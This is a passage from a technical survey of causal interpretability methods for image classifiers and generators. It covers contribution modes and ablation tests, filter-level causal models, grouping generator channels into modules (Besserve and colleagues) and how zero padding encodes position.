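In the section on costs, a simple gradient estimate gave V a contribution of zero because the output, the smaller of V and 1, is flat at V = 3. If V instead rises from 0 to 3 in ten steps of 0.3, the slope is 1 at the first three steps and 0 at the other seven. The estimated contribution is then 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, close to the true effect of 1. Melander and colleagues also use ten steps. On their hardware, processing 50,000 images in 16 layers of ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier, took about 4.1 hours, compared with 1.3 hours using one gradient per image.

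With enough steps, the contributions of all neurons in a layer add up to the difference between the output for the actual image and the output for the baseline. But a neuron's contribution can differ from the effect of ablating it. Suppose the output is A × B, and A and B grow in proportion from zero to 2 and 3. Each gets a contribution of 3, for a total of 6, but setting either one to zero removes all 6. Contributions divide the credit among neurons that work together, so the analyst still needs to ablate a neuron to find out what happens without it.

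For each image, Melander and colleagues explain the score of the class that the network ranks highest. They add up each channel's contributions to this score across all positions, which gives one number per channel. The result for each layer is a table with a row for every channel and a column for each of the 50,000 images. In every layer they examined, the contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than the activity was.

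To find channels that contribute together, a sparse autoencoder then approximates each image's list of contributions as a sum of a few patterns, called modes, each with one weight per channel. With four channels, the contributions (2, 1, 1, 3) might be the sum of the modes (2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 3), so the first two channels act together in one mode and the last two in the other. The autoencoder in the main experiments learns three times as many modes as there are channels. One channel can have weight in several modes, so the modes do not divide the channels into separate groups. The reconstructions accounted for 85% of the variation in the contributions, on average across layers.

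Melander and colleagues train the autoencoder without class labels, then look for the mode that is most active on images of a given class, such as pandas. These modes followed classes more closely than single channels did. They also did better than modes from an autoencoder trained on activations, especially in the middle layers.

### The ablation and preservation tests

To test whether the modes matter for classification, Melander and colleagues selected the channels with the largest weights in the mode that best matched a class. They removed these channels in an ablation test and all the others in a preservation test. Ablating 2% of a layer's channels, chosen from the two modes that best matched black widow spiders, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and barely changed accuracy on the others. When only the selected channels remained, the network was accurate on black widows and failed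 on every other class.

Across all 1,000 classes, ablating channels from contribution modes worked better than ablating channels from activation modes, and it took fewer channels to eliminate a class. The ablations became much more effective between the sixth and seventh blocks of the network. Removing the channels of all dog-related modes in late layers stopped the network from recognizing dogs, a broader category than a single class, and had little effect on other animals and objects.

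The ablation test is the stronger of the two. A network that labelled every picture "black widow" would pass the preservation test, because it would be right on every black widow and wrong on all other classes. To rule this out, an analyst has to count how often the reduced network gives the target label to pictures of other classes.

Melander and colleagues also applied CODEC to ViT-B, a vision transformer. ViT-B has no convolutional channels, so they treated each entry of its hidden vectors as a channel and the image patches as positions. Contribution modes again worked better than activation modes, but ablation was less effective than in ResNet-50. In the deeper half of the transformer, ablating the activation modes for a class harmed other classes more than the class itself. The results may be weaker partly because the method sums over patches, and a transformer's architecture doesn't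 force an entry to play the same role in every patch.

### What the sum over positions hides

A channel can raise the score for a class at one position and lower it at another. Here are the contributions of two channels with 2×2 maps:

```
channel 1    channel 2
 6  0         0  0
 0 -5         1  0
```

The neurons' contributions sum to 1 in each channel. If effects add up, zeroing either whole channel lowers the score by 1, so the sum correctly predicts what happens when the channel is the variable. The sum is misleading about anything smaller, because channel 1 has a large influence that depends on where things are in the picture, while channel 2 has hardly any. Zeroing only the top-left neuron of channel 1 lowers the score by 6, and covering the bottom-right part of the picture could raise it by 5.

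For one analysis, Melander and colleagues summed each channel's positive and negative contributions over positions separately, which gives channel 1 the pair (6, −5). They found that in the early layers of ResNet-50, channels with large positive contributions also tend to have large negative ones, so much of this cancels when the two are added. The relationship weakens deeper in the network.

Their formula for the modes works in the opposite order, adding up the contributions across positions and then keeping only positive totals. If the −5 in channel 1 were −7, the total would be −1 and the formula would replace it with 0. The channel would drop out of the search for modes in that image, although one of its neurons contributes 6. Separating the signs first, as Melander and colleagues do for the vision transformer, avoids this but requires two numbers per channel. It still doesn't record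 where the contributions come from.

Contributions can also cancel between channels, so what a channel appears to contain can differ from what it adds to the decision. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026) reconstructs the input image from single channels in the last stage of several classifiers. Most of these reconstructions show the entire scene. Combining the channels that count in favour of a class gives a picture with both foreground and background, and so does combining the channels that count against it. Adding the two pictures with their signs cancels much of the background and leaves the foreground.

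Shu then ranked channels by how strongly their reconstructions concentrated on the tail of one Birman cat, and removed 70% of the channels in three orders. The average probability of "Birman" on other pictures of the breed was 0.61 when the tail channels were removed first, 0.88 when they were removed last and 0.83 when the order was random. The ranking therefore carries over from one image to others. But the probability was still fairly high after random removal, so removing one channel from such a layer will often have little effect even if the network uses that channel.

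### Filters or neurons as the variables of a causal model

The experiments described so far measure effects without a complete causal model. In *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference*, Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues (2018) built such a model for three image classifiers, with convolutional filters as the variables. They reduced each filter's activation map to its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and fitted a linear equation that predicts each filter's norm from the norms of all the filters in the previous layer. The data for these fits included runs in which they had zeroed a random 10% of a layer's filters.

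The fitted equations can classify images by themselves, without the network:

| Network | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of the causal model |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.910 | 0.902 |
| ResNet32 | 0.924 | 0.727 |
| LeNet5 | 0.706 | 0.830 |

One number per map seems to be nearly enough for VGG19, but the causal model of ResNet32 loses about 20 points of accuracy. The causal model of LeNet5 also fails, because it is right much more often than the network, whereas a faithful model would reproduce the network's mistakes. Narendra and colleagues rank filters by how much zeroing each one lowers the causal model's accuracy. That ranking is only as good as the causal model's match to the network under interventions, which accuracy on ordinary images doesn't establish.

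They also tried to reduce each map to one bit that recorded whether its norm was below a cutoff. The best equations predicted single bits with an average accuracy of about 99%, yet the model as a whole classified images worse than random guessing. Accurate predictions for each variable don't guarantee an accurate model, since errors can build up from layer to layer and the bit may leave out information that the next layer uses.

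The norm's one advantage over the mean is that setting it to zero specifies exactly one map, the one whose entries are all zero. Any other norm is shared by many maps that may have different effects, which is the problem described in the section on causal models.

*CausAdv* (2024) also uses filters but needs no fitted equations. It removes the filters of the last convolutional layer one at a time and counts a filter as causal if its effect score, based on the change in the predicted probability, is above zero. This is simple and exact for single filters, but two filters that can replace each other, like A and B in the foliage example, may both count as non-causal.

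When neurons are the variables in a causal model, the network's own formulas are the equations. In *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022) use such a model to find the neurons behind an unwanted behaviour. For each hidden neuron, they fix its value, run many inputs and compute the average amount of the behaviour. They then adjust the weights of the 10% of neurons with the largest effects.

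In a 139-neuron network that predicts income, testing all the hidden neurons took two minutes. Adjusting 13 of them reduced the difference in predictions between men and women from 1.3 to 0.7 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.86. In the same study's image classifiers, which have between 31,610 and 107,595 neurons, Sun and colleagues repaired only the fully connected layers at the end, reasoning that convolutional layers mostly extract local features. This repair reduced the success rate of a hidden trigger, which made the networks give a chosen wrong answer, from over 98% to less than 1%.

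The errors in the table come from replacing maps with norms and the network's functions with linear equations. A filter-level model that keeps whole maps needs neither replacement, so the exactness of the neuron-level model isn't an argument against using filters as variables.

In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) looks for relations between groups of neurons. Each neuron can be in the group of causes, the group of effects or neither, so there are up to 3ⁿ combinations for *n* neurons, or 6,561 for a network with eight hidden neurons. Bleher's method builds larger groups only from smaller ones that passed the test, and the experiments use networks with about eight hidden neurons.

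To suppress a group of neurons, Bleher changes the input gradually until they become inactive, and records which other neurons change too. This keeps the network in natural states, but all the neurons share the same input, so two of them can change together without either influencing the other. Some of the resulting links run from a later layer back to an earlier one, which can't happen when an analyst overwrites a neuron. Networks with random weights gave structures about as large as those of trained networks, so a large structure is not evidence that training produced it.

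### VAEs and diffusion models

In *Causal Intervention Framework for Variational Auto Encoder Mechanistic Interpretability*, Roy (2025) intervenes on three types of VAE trained on simple shapes. Roy changes the shape in an input image, copies one channel's activations from that run into the run on the original image, and measures how much of the change in the latent vector this reproduces. In the first layer, channels 4, 12 and 23 had the strongest effects.

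These channels belong to the encoder, which takes images as input. The decoder is the part of a VAE that corresponds to a GAN generator. For the decoder's channels, Roy reports only how much their responses vary across different changes in the input, which doesn't show what any of them contributes to the output image.

There are also reasons to doubt the encoder results. Roy ranks the same three channels highest in all three types of VAE, although channel numbering is arbitrary and separately trained networks have no obvious reason to agree on it. The reported averages for a score of whether a unit responds to one factor or several are as low as 0.493, but the score's formula can't give a value below 1. Chouman and colleagues also include a VAE, but they change its latent inputs, not its channels. Neither study confirms or contradicts the GAN findings.

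Diffusion models, which Roy names as a next step, start from random noise and run the same network many times, removing some of the noise each time. A channel produces a new map in every run, so the variable could also be defined as the map from a single run or the maps from all of them. With 50 runs, ablating a channel could mean zeroing one map or all 50. The effects may differ, because early runs tend to settle the picture's layout and late runs tend to settle its details.

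An analyst could still segment the finished image and compute an average causal effect as in *GAN Dissection*, but would have to specify which runs of the network to intervene on, as well as which channels and positions. Many diffusion models also have connections that carry information around their middle layers, and they receive the text prompt at several points. An object could therefore survive an ablation, as in BigGAN, because the information that produces it takes another route. The figure of 20 channels for removing most of the people from a conference room applies to one layer of one Progressive GAN, and the number for a diffusion model could be quite different.

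## Dividing a generator's channels into modules

The searches in the previous section start from something an analyst can name, such as trees, and look for the channels that produce it. Besserve and colleagues instead divide a whole layer of a generator into groups of channels first, and then look at what each group contributes to the picture. They want groups that an analyst can change independently, for example to give a generated face different hair without changing anything else.

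### Why groups can be independent when single channels aren't

The approach is based on the independence of mechanisms, a principle from research on causality. According to this principle, one can change each of the mechanisms that produce some data without affecting the others. For example, replacing a light bulb changes the lighting in a photograph of a room but not the shape of the chairs. A generator organized in the same way would have separate parts for the lighting and the chairs.

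A single neuron or channel is often too small to treat as an independent part, because its values depend on those of others. Merging the dependent neurons or channels into one variable puts the dependence inside that variable, so it no longer restricts the values that other variables can take.

Suppose a layer has two channels, A and B, and each can be in state 0 or 1. The table compares a generator in which the channels vary independently with one in which they are tied.

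| State of A and B | Free channels | Tied channels |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | occurs | occurs |
| 0, 1 | occurs | never occurs |
| 1, 0 | occurs | never occurs |
| 1, 1 | occurs | occurs |

When channels A and B are free, each is a module. An analyst can copy A from any image into any other and get a pair of values that the generator also produces by itself. When the channels are tied, so that A and B always have the same value, copying only A between two images in which it differs gives a pair that the generator never produces by itself. The analyst can still merge A and B into a single variable with two values, (0, 0) and (1, 1), and copy both channels together.

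Only the possible combinations matter, not how often they occur. If each of the two matching pairs occurs in 49% of images and each of the two mixed pairs in 1%, A and B are strongly correlated but still free. Besserve and colleagues see this as an advantage over earlier methods, which looked for statistically independent factors. But ignoring frequency also means that faithful hybrids can look unusual. If an analyst takes A from one randomly chosen image and B from another, half of the hybrids have a mixed pair, compared with 2% of ordinary images.

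### Intrinsic disentanglement

Researchers often call a generator disentangled if changing one latent input, or a few, changes one property of the image, such as the lighting. Besserve and colleagues call this extrinsic disentanglement and define a counterpart for internal variables. Let T be a continuous transformation that turns every image the generator can produce into another such image. T is intrinsically disentangled with respect to a set E of internal variables if there is a change T′ that affects only the variables in E and satisfies

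T(Y(v)) = Y(T′(v))

for all internal values v that occur naturally. Y(v) is the image that the generator computes from v. Editing the finished image with T thus gives the same result as changing the variables in E and running the remaining layers.

This is easy if E is the whole layer, because any continuous change that takes natural states to natural states then qualifies. It becomes informative when E is small enough to have a specific role. A property like hair colour is disentangled if all the transformations that change only hair colour use the same set E. Hair colour and hair length are disentangled from each other if their sets don't overlap.

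Besserve and colleagues prove that a counterfactual mapping is faithful exactly when it is intrinsically disentangled with respect to E, the set of internal variables it changes. The proof assumes that each image determines the generator's internal variables and that the new values depend continuously on the latent inputs. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, because a counterfactual changes only the variables in E, and a faithful one also yields an image the generator can produce.

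A faithful result doesn't prove that the channels form a module. Suppose A and B are always both 0 or both 1, and the output is max(A, B). The generator normally outputs 0 or 1, and the unnatural pair (1, 0) also gives 1. If the output were A + B, the generator would normally give 0 or 2, and the same pair would give an abnormal output of 1. Good-looking hybrids are therefore some evidence that channels combine freely, but the later layers may also have turned an incompatible combination into a normal output.

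### Grouping channels by their influence maps

Instead of searching through sets of channels, Besserve and colleagues start from single channels and merge those that affect similar parts of the image:

1. Compute an influence map for each channel, and average it over red, green and blue to get one number per pixel.
2. Smooth each map by replacing every pixel with the average of a small rectangle around it.
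3. Set a threshold at the map's 75th percentile, so that the quarter of the pixels with the most influence becomes 1 and the rest becomes 0.
4. Put the maps in a table S, with one row per channel and one column per pixel.
5. Choose a number of groups, K, and use non-negative matrix factorization to approximate S as the product W × H.
6. Assign each channel to the group with the largest weight in its row of W.

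Each of the K rows of H is a template, a pattern the size of the image. The entries of W are the weights of each template in each channel's map. For 64 channels and images of 64×64 pixels, S has 64 rows of 4,096 entries. With three groups, H has three templates and W has 64 rows of three weights. Because no entry can be negative, templates can add to each other but never cancel, so they tend to correspond to separate parts of an image.

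Unlike the groups in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, these stay the same across images, because the rows of S contain effects averaged over many images. Each channel also belongs to exactly one group.

Here is a small example with images of 12 pixels:

```
channel 1   1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
channel 2   0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1
channel 3   0 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0
```

Suppose the factorization finds two templates, one covering the first three pixels and the other the last three. The best weights for channel 3 are 2/3 for the first template and 1/3 for the second. The procedure puts the channel in the first group, although a third of its marked pixels are in the area the second template covers.

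The threshold also discards the strength of each effect. A channel that changes its most affected pixels by 50 brightness levels gets the same kind of row as one that changes them by 0.1. This stops a few strong channels from dominating the templates, but channels with almost no influence are still assigned to a group.

### What the toy model proves

Besserve and colleagues prove that this kind of procedure recovers the correct groups in a simple generator with K latent inputs. Their result makes several assumptions:

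- The latent inputs are independent and have the same distribution.
- Each latent input feeds its own group of hidden variables and no others.
- Each group affects its own set of pixels, and these sets meet conditions that make the groups distinguishable.
- The weights are random draws from a continuous distribution, and the number of dimensions increases from the latent inputs to the image.

Under these assumptions, the influence maps of all variables in a group cover the same pixels. After thresholding, the table S contains only K different rows, and there is only one way to factorize it into K templates. The weights then show which variables belong together.

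The second assumption already makes each group a module, so the result shows that the method can find modules where they exist, but not whether a trained generator has any. The threshold used in practice is also cruder than the theory requires, because it cuts off part of any area larger than a quarter of the image.

### Three groups in face generators

In 2018, Besserve and colleagues tested the method on two generators of 64×64-pixel faces trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. One was the decoder of a VAE and the other a DCGAN, an early type of convolutional GAN. In a middle layer of the VAE, three groups gave clear templates for the background, the face and the hair. Copying the face group from one image into another changed the second person's facial features but kept their hair, with no visible seams.

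To check the number of groups, Besserve and colleagues randomly split the influence maps into three parts. They clustered the first and second parts together, then the second and third, and compared the two runs' labels for the second part. More than 90% of the labels agreed with three groups, but considerably fewer did with four. K-means, a standard clustering method, did worse than non-negative matrix factorization. The two runs' templates were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9 (1 means identical). This shows that the groups don't depend much on which channels the analyst includes, although stable groups aren't necessarily independent.

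Some channels had influence maps that spread over several templates. Leaving these channels out made the groups purer but weakened the effects of intervening on the groups. Larger groups generally had more influence on the image, roughly in proportion to their number of channels, so an analyst comparing two groups should take their sizes into account. The relationship was less regular in the layer closest to the output, where groups of the same size could have quite different effects.

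A better generator didn't always give better hybrids. Besserve and colleagues also trained a VAE with β at a tenth of its usual value. This parameter controls the trade-off between sharp reconstructions and good images from random latent vectors. The pictures improved overall, but the hybrids looked slightly more artificial, with both people's hair faintly overlaid.

The DCGAN also gave three stable groups, but they matched familiar concepts less well. One covered the eyes, the mouth and the top of the head, another the rest of the face, and the third the sides of the image, including both hair and background. The hybrids still looked good. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles, the procedure was harder to adjust, although some channels clearly affected the foreground object and others affected the background.

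### Larger generators and hybrids of two classes

The 2020 version of the paper adds BigGAN and BEGAN, another face generator. In both models, clear effects required intervening on two successive layers, probably because skip connections carry the original information around a single changed layer.

Besserve and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to compare BEGAN's hybrids with real photographs and with ordinary generated faces. They used 10,000 images of each kind and divided all distances by the distance between real and generated faces.

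| Images | Distance from real photographs | Distance from ordinary generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generated faces | 1.00 | 0 |
| Hybrids, first group | 1.02 | 0.04 |
| Hybrids, second group | 1.14 | 0.09 |
| Hybrids, third group | 1.16 | 0.10 |

The hybrids are thus 2% to 16% further from real photographs than the generator's normal output, which Besserve and colleagues interpret as a sign that they look plausible. But an intervention that changed nothing would get the best possible scores, 1 and 0. The first group's low scores could therefore mean either that its maps fit well into other faces or that they have little influence. An analyst also needs the group's average influence to tell which.

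The hybrids from the second and third groups are also closer to each other, at 0.045, than to ordinary generated faces. The two interventions therefore seem to shift the image statistics in partly the same direction, perhaps because mixing two faces leaves similar traces whichever group the analyst copies.

In BigGAN, Besserve and colleagues mixed channels between classes, such as teddy bears with koalas and cocks with ostriches. They did this in each of four blocks of layers. For each hybrid, they measured an image classifier's uncertainty as the entropy of its probabilities for ten classes. Entropy is 0 if one class has all the probability, 1 bit if two classes have half each, and about 3.3 bits if all ten are equally likely.

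For the teddy bear and koala hybrids, entropy was much lower when the change was in the earliest of the four blocks. These hybrids had well-rendered textures, so Besserve and colleagues suggest that texture is important to the classifier. In a later block, the group of channels that gave poorer images also gave higher entropy. Mixed shapes can also cause high entropy. One group produced birds that combined the shapes of a cock and an ostrich, and the classifier was uncertain about those too.

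Besserve and colleagues then gave three teddy bear hybrids to four classifiers. Each picture was roughly a teddy bear in a koala's usual surroundings, so they counted "teddy" as the right answer.

| Classifier | First hybrid | Second hybrid | Third hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet V2 50 | koala | koala | koala |
| Inception V3 | koala | koala | teddy |
| NASNet Large | koala | teddy | teddy |
| Inception ResNet V2 | koala | teddy | koala |

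Besserve and colleagues conclude that NASNet Large is more robust to a change of surroundings than the other classifiers. Three images are too few to support a ranking, since NASNet Large is only one image ahead of two of the others. All four classifiers called the first hybrid a koala, but it's unclear whether they all relied on the background or the intervention had given the toy some of a koala's features. The test needs many hybrids, and people who don't know how the images were made should say what object each one shows.

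### Whether the groups are really independent

The proof that a group is a module relies on separate latent inputs, which an ordinary generator doesn't have. Exact independence is demanding because the dimensions of groups that combine freely add up, and the total is limited. The DCGAN has 150 latent inputs, so the natural states of any layer have at most 150 dimensions. One group could vary in 100 dimensions and another in 50, for example, but not both in 100. A single map has 256 numbers, enough to vary in all 150 dimensions. If it did, the other channels could not vary independently of it.

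Besserve and colleagues doubt that exact independence holds unless the network's designer enforces it, but suggest that it may hold approximately. For example, a latent input may have only a tiny effect on the hair channels, but that effect adds a full dimension to the count even if nobody could see it in the image. In the published abstract, they claim modularity between groups of channels only "to a certain degree".

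Another option is to build the separation into the generator instead of searching for modules after training, as Sauer and Geiger do in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*. They want to use the resulting images to train classifiers that rely less on shortcuts such as texture and background. This approach doesn't help an analyst who has to explain an existing generator.

Another problem is that influence maps record where a channel acts but not what it changes. Suppose one channel raises the red value of the hair pixels by 20 and another raises their blue value by 20. Averaged over the three colours, both have an influence of about 6.7 at the same pixels, so they end up in the same group. Conversely, two channels that draw the same object would have different maps if one draws it in a fixed place and the other draws it wherever the latent inputs place it, because the second channel's map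 would spread across the image.

CelebA suits the method well because its faces are aligned, so eyes, mouth and hair appear in similar places in every picture. Besserve and colleagues acknowledge that other data may need a different way of describing effects. They suggest principal component analysis, which summarizes the main patterns in a set of changes, or its nonlinear extensions. An analyst could also keep the sign and colour of each pixel difference, which would separate the red channel from the blue one in the example.

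Like other tests of single channels, influence maps can miss channels that substitute for each other. The map of such a channel may be mostly noise, but the threshold still marks a quarter of the pixels, so the channel ends up in a group anyway. Computing influence maps for the finished groups shows whether their combined effect matches the template, although it can't identify every channel in the wrong group.

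### FluoHair: changing what a group does

Besserve, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Independent Mechanisms for Extrapolation in Generative Models*, used groups of channels to generate people with fluorescent hair, which hardly occurs in CelebA. They clustered the channels in the last hidden layer of a VAE into three groups and picked the group for hair. They then reversed the sign of every weight that multiplies a hair channel in the next layer, which turns all the channels into red, green and blue values.

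Suppose the hair channels contribute (−0.20, −0.15, −0.30) to the red, green and blue of a pixel, and the other channels contribute (0.60, 0.40, 0.45). The sum is (0.40, 0.25, 0.15), a brown. With the signs reversed, the hair channels contribute (0.20, 0.15, 0.30), and the sum is (0.80, 0.55, 0.75), a pink. To make hair green or blue, Besserve and colleagues also swapped which colours the weights feed.

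The activation maps of the hair channels stay the same, so the haircut keeps its shape. Hybridization replaces the value of a variable, while FluoHair replaces part of the function that turns the variable into an image. FluoHair also partly answers the objection about influence maps. The group specifies where the hair is, and the weights of the next layer specify how it affects each colour. This relies on how images encode colour, so the method doesn't apply directly to other properties.

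### Training need not produce independent mechanisms

FluoHair works because one layer determines the shape of the hair and the next determines its colour. Besserve and colleagues also study when training fails to give successive layers separate roles like these. Their example is a toy generator of eyes, in which the first layer marks two points and the second draws an eye at each. Stretching the first layer's output should move the eyes apart without changing their shape. But training only constrains the final images, and many other pairs of layers produce exactly the same images.

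In a simplified version of the model, each layer multiplies several numbers by its own factors, so the output depends only on the products. The table shows an example with four numbers. Reversing the order of the first layer's factors represents stretching.

| | First layer | Second layer | Product | Product after reversing the first layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True mechanism | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1, 3, 1, 3 | 1, 3, 3, 9 | 3, 9, 1, 3 |
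| Learned solution | 1, √3, √3, 3 | 1, √3, √3, 3 | 1, 3, 3, 9 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |

Both rows give the same products and fit the data perfectly, but the intervention affects them differently. Besserve and colleagues show that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, tends to drift towards solutions in which both layers have the same factors, as in the second row.

They detect the problem with a ratio that compares the two layers:

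ratio = average of (first factor² × second factor²) / (average of first factor² × average of second factor²)

This ratio is 25 / (5 × 5) = 1 for the true mechanism and 25 / (4 × 4), or about 1.56, for the learned solution. A ratio of 1 means the product is no larger than we would expect after randomly rearranging one layer's factors. In a convolutional network, the factors correspond to the strengths of coarse and fine patterns in the layers' filters.

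Besserve and colleagues then stretched all the maps in one layer of a VAE horizontally by a factor of 1.5. In the intermediate layer, this moved the eyes apart while mostly preserving the size of each eye. In the next layer, it caused slight vertical artifacts after 10,000 training steps and stronger ones after 50,000. Training that also pushed the ratio towards 1 limited this deterioration. The stretch may have worked better in the intermediate layer because that layer has more channels, which gives training more ways to fit the images without distorting each one.

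These experiments concern layers, whereas the hair and face modules are groups of channels within a layer. But in both cases, a generator can make good pictures without having separable parts. A group that an analyst can change safely at one stage of training may not be safe to change later, so the analyst should repeat the tests after further training.

### Grouping channels by weights or correlations

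An analyst can also group channels without looking at generated pictures. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) treat the channels of an image classifier as points in a graph and compare two ways of connecting them. The first connects channels in adjacent layers, with a strength equal to the sum of the absolute weights in the kernel between them. The second uses the squared rank correlation between the channels' overall activity across many images. They then use spectral clustering to look for groups of channels with strong connections inside the group and weak connections to the rest.

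The two graphs measure different things from influence maps. The weight graph can group two hair channels in the same layer, even though there are no weights between them, because they connect to the same channels in neighbouring layers. Correlations can detect channels that are tied, like A and B in the first example of this section, a constraint that influence maps ignore. But correlations can't distinguish a rare combination from an impossible one, and they don't show whether either channel affects the image.

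Some clustering of the weights could arise by chance, so *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), an earlier work by some of the same researchers, compares a trained network with 50 copies whose weights have been shuffled. This comparison tests whether the connections have more structure than chance would give, but not whether the groups do anything recognizable.

Hod and colleagues tested the function of their groups by removing each one and comparing the effect with that of removing each of 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. In VGG-16, a classifier trained on ImageNet, removing a typical group reduced accuracy by roughly 1.1 to 1.5 times as much as removing a random one. In ResNet18, removing a typical group had slightly less effect than removing a random one, although an unusually large number of groups ranked among the most important.

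They also searched for an image that strongly activates a whole group. The search worked better for their groups than for random ones in most of the larger networks, which suggests that the channels in a group respond to related features. The groups weren't specialized for particular classes, and removing a group often affected the classes more evenly than removing random channels.

Hod and colleagues found no clear overall difference between grouping by weights and grouping by correlations, though there were exceptions in individual tests. In a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, correlation groups responded to their best images about twice as strongly as random groups did to theirs, while weight groups responded no more strongly than random groups, or even less strongly.

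Several studies from 2025 and 2026 use a score called modularity, which has a different meaning from the free combination of values that Besserve and colleagues study. It measures whether the connections inside groups are stronger than one would expect by chance:

Q = (1 / 2m) × sum over i and j in the same group of (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ / 2m)

Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between channels i and j, kᵢ is the total strength of all connections to channel i, and m is the total strength of all connections in the network. Suppose the only connections are between channels 1 and 2 and between channels 3 and 4, each with strength 1. Grouping the connected pairs gives Q = 0.5, putting all four channels in one group gives 0, and grouping 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 gives −0.5.

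An algorithm can maximize Q without the analyst choosing K. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) starts with every neuron in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups that raise Q the most. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) uses a related method, the Louvain algorithm, as a baseline for reinforcement learning networks, but reports that it is limited because neural networks differ from the networks it was designed for. The study also compares groups found from weights with groups found from correlated activity. An analyst could check whether either kind agrees with the groups found from influence maps.

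*Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) computes Q from correlations between neurons' activities in recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) addresses another weakness of the earlier graphs, which treat positive and negative weights alike. Its score rises with positive connections within a group and falls with negative ones. The paper tries 2 to 10 groups, with five random starts for each number, and keeps the division with the highest score.

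Training can also encourage modular structure. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) groups neurons that receive input from similar sources, and finds that a training penalty inspired by noise in biological neurons makes these groups more distinct. But a group with few connections to others can still share latent inputs with them, so an analyst would need to test separately whether its values can occur in any combination with those of the other groups.

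Research on diffusion models more often starts from parts that the architecture already separates. According to *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026), earlier experiments found that cross-attention layers bring in the content of the text prompt, while self-attention layers have more influence on the spatial layout. An analyst can therefore divide the model coarsely without clustering, but a single attention layer can still handle many different objects.

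Another option is to group channels by the visual features they share. Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) do this for image classifiers in *NeurFlow*. For each channel they want to explain, they collect the 50 image patches that activate it most and use integrated gradients to find the 16 channels in the previous layer that contribute most to its response. They then sort the patches that most activate each of these 16 channels into sets of similar patches, and group channels that have similar sets.

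In one layer of GoogLeNet, removing the selected channels reduced accuracy almost to zero, while removing random channels had little effect. In ResNet50, Cao and colleagues found separate groups of channels for bees, pink petals and green backgrounds, which all contributed to the label "bee". Removing the petal or background groups changed the prediction for images the network had wrongly labelled as bees, but removing random channels made almost no difference.

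These tests show that the classifier relies on the groups, but they don't show that the groups can vary independently. A channel that responds to both petals and leaves can belong to two groups, so removing the petal group may also remove part of the response to leaves.

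## Splitting channels that mix positions or concepts

Grouping makes variables larger, but a single channel can already be too large. A channel that responds to both petals and leaves still mixes the two concepts however an analyst groups it with others. A channel can also work differently at different positions, so its activation map isn't really one variable. The analyst needs new axes across the channels to separate concepts, and needs to split the activation map by position to separate the different behaviors.

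### How a network can tell where the border is

Because of weight sharing, one might expect an activation of 3 to mean the same thing everywhere in a map. But most convolutional layers use zero padding, which adds a frame of zeros around the input so that the filter also fits at the border and the map keeps its size. Here is the filter from the first section, with −1 in its left column and 1 in its right column, applied to a plain wall of ones:

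```
padded input      activation map
0 0 0 0 0 0
0 1 1 1 1 0       2  0  0 -2
0 1 1 1 1 0       3  0  0 -3
0 1 1 1 1 0       3  0  0 -3
0 1 1 1 1 0       2  0  0 -2
0 0 0 0 0 0
```

The wall has no edges, but the map contains a 3 at the left border, the same value the filter gave for a real bright strip. Later layers can carry this signal towards the centre, by one position per layer if their filters are 3×3.

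Islam, Jia and Bruce (*How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, 2020) tested whether trained classifiers' activations contain information about position. They kept the classifiers' weights fixed and trained one extra convolutional layer to predict each pixel's horizontal position from the activations. The rank correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.74 for VGG-16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, compared with 0.01 when the extra layer received only the image. The classifiers' correlations were even higher for plain white images, so the position information doesn't come from what the pictures show.

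Removing the padding from VGG-16 lowered the correlation to 0.38. The researchers didn't retrain the network after removing it, so some of the drop may come from general disruption to the network. Position was easier to read from deeper layers, with a correlation of 0.10 for the first block of layers and 0.66 for the fifth.

Being able to read a position from the activations doesn't prove that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, zeroed channels in a network that segments street scenes. They chose the channels by averaging each channel's map into one number and comparing these averages between each image and its mirror image. A channel whose average changes a lot probably responds to where things are. Zeroing the 500 of 2,048 channels whose averages changed most lowered the network's IoU score from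 74.0% to 64.7%, while zeroing 500 random channels lowered it to 70.5%.

A mirror image also reverses the direction of every edge, so an ordinary edge detector could rank highly in this test. To check for this, Islam and colleagues repeated the ranking with mirrored filters and saw a similar pattern. They also ranked channels by whether they responded more to pedestrians on the left or on the right. Zeroing the "left" channels did more damage in the left half of the picture than zeroing the "right" channels.

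The average over a channel's map can still contain information about position. If a channel is active only for objects on the left, its average is higher when the object is on the left. Replacing maps with their averages may therefore fail to remove information about position.

### Blind spots and structured borders

Later layers can turn a small border effect into a large one. Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, investigated a traffic-light detector that found a light in one video frame and missed it in the next. They gave the network an input of all zeros, so any pattern in its feature maps came from the network itself. Lines appeared along the borders of the maps in the second layer, grew thicker with depth, and began to move inwards from the eighth layer. The final layers gave these lines enough weight to create a horizontal band in which the detector missed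 traffic lights.

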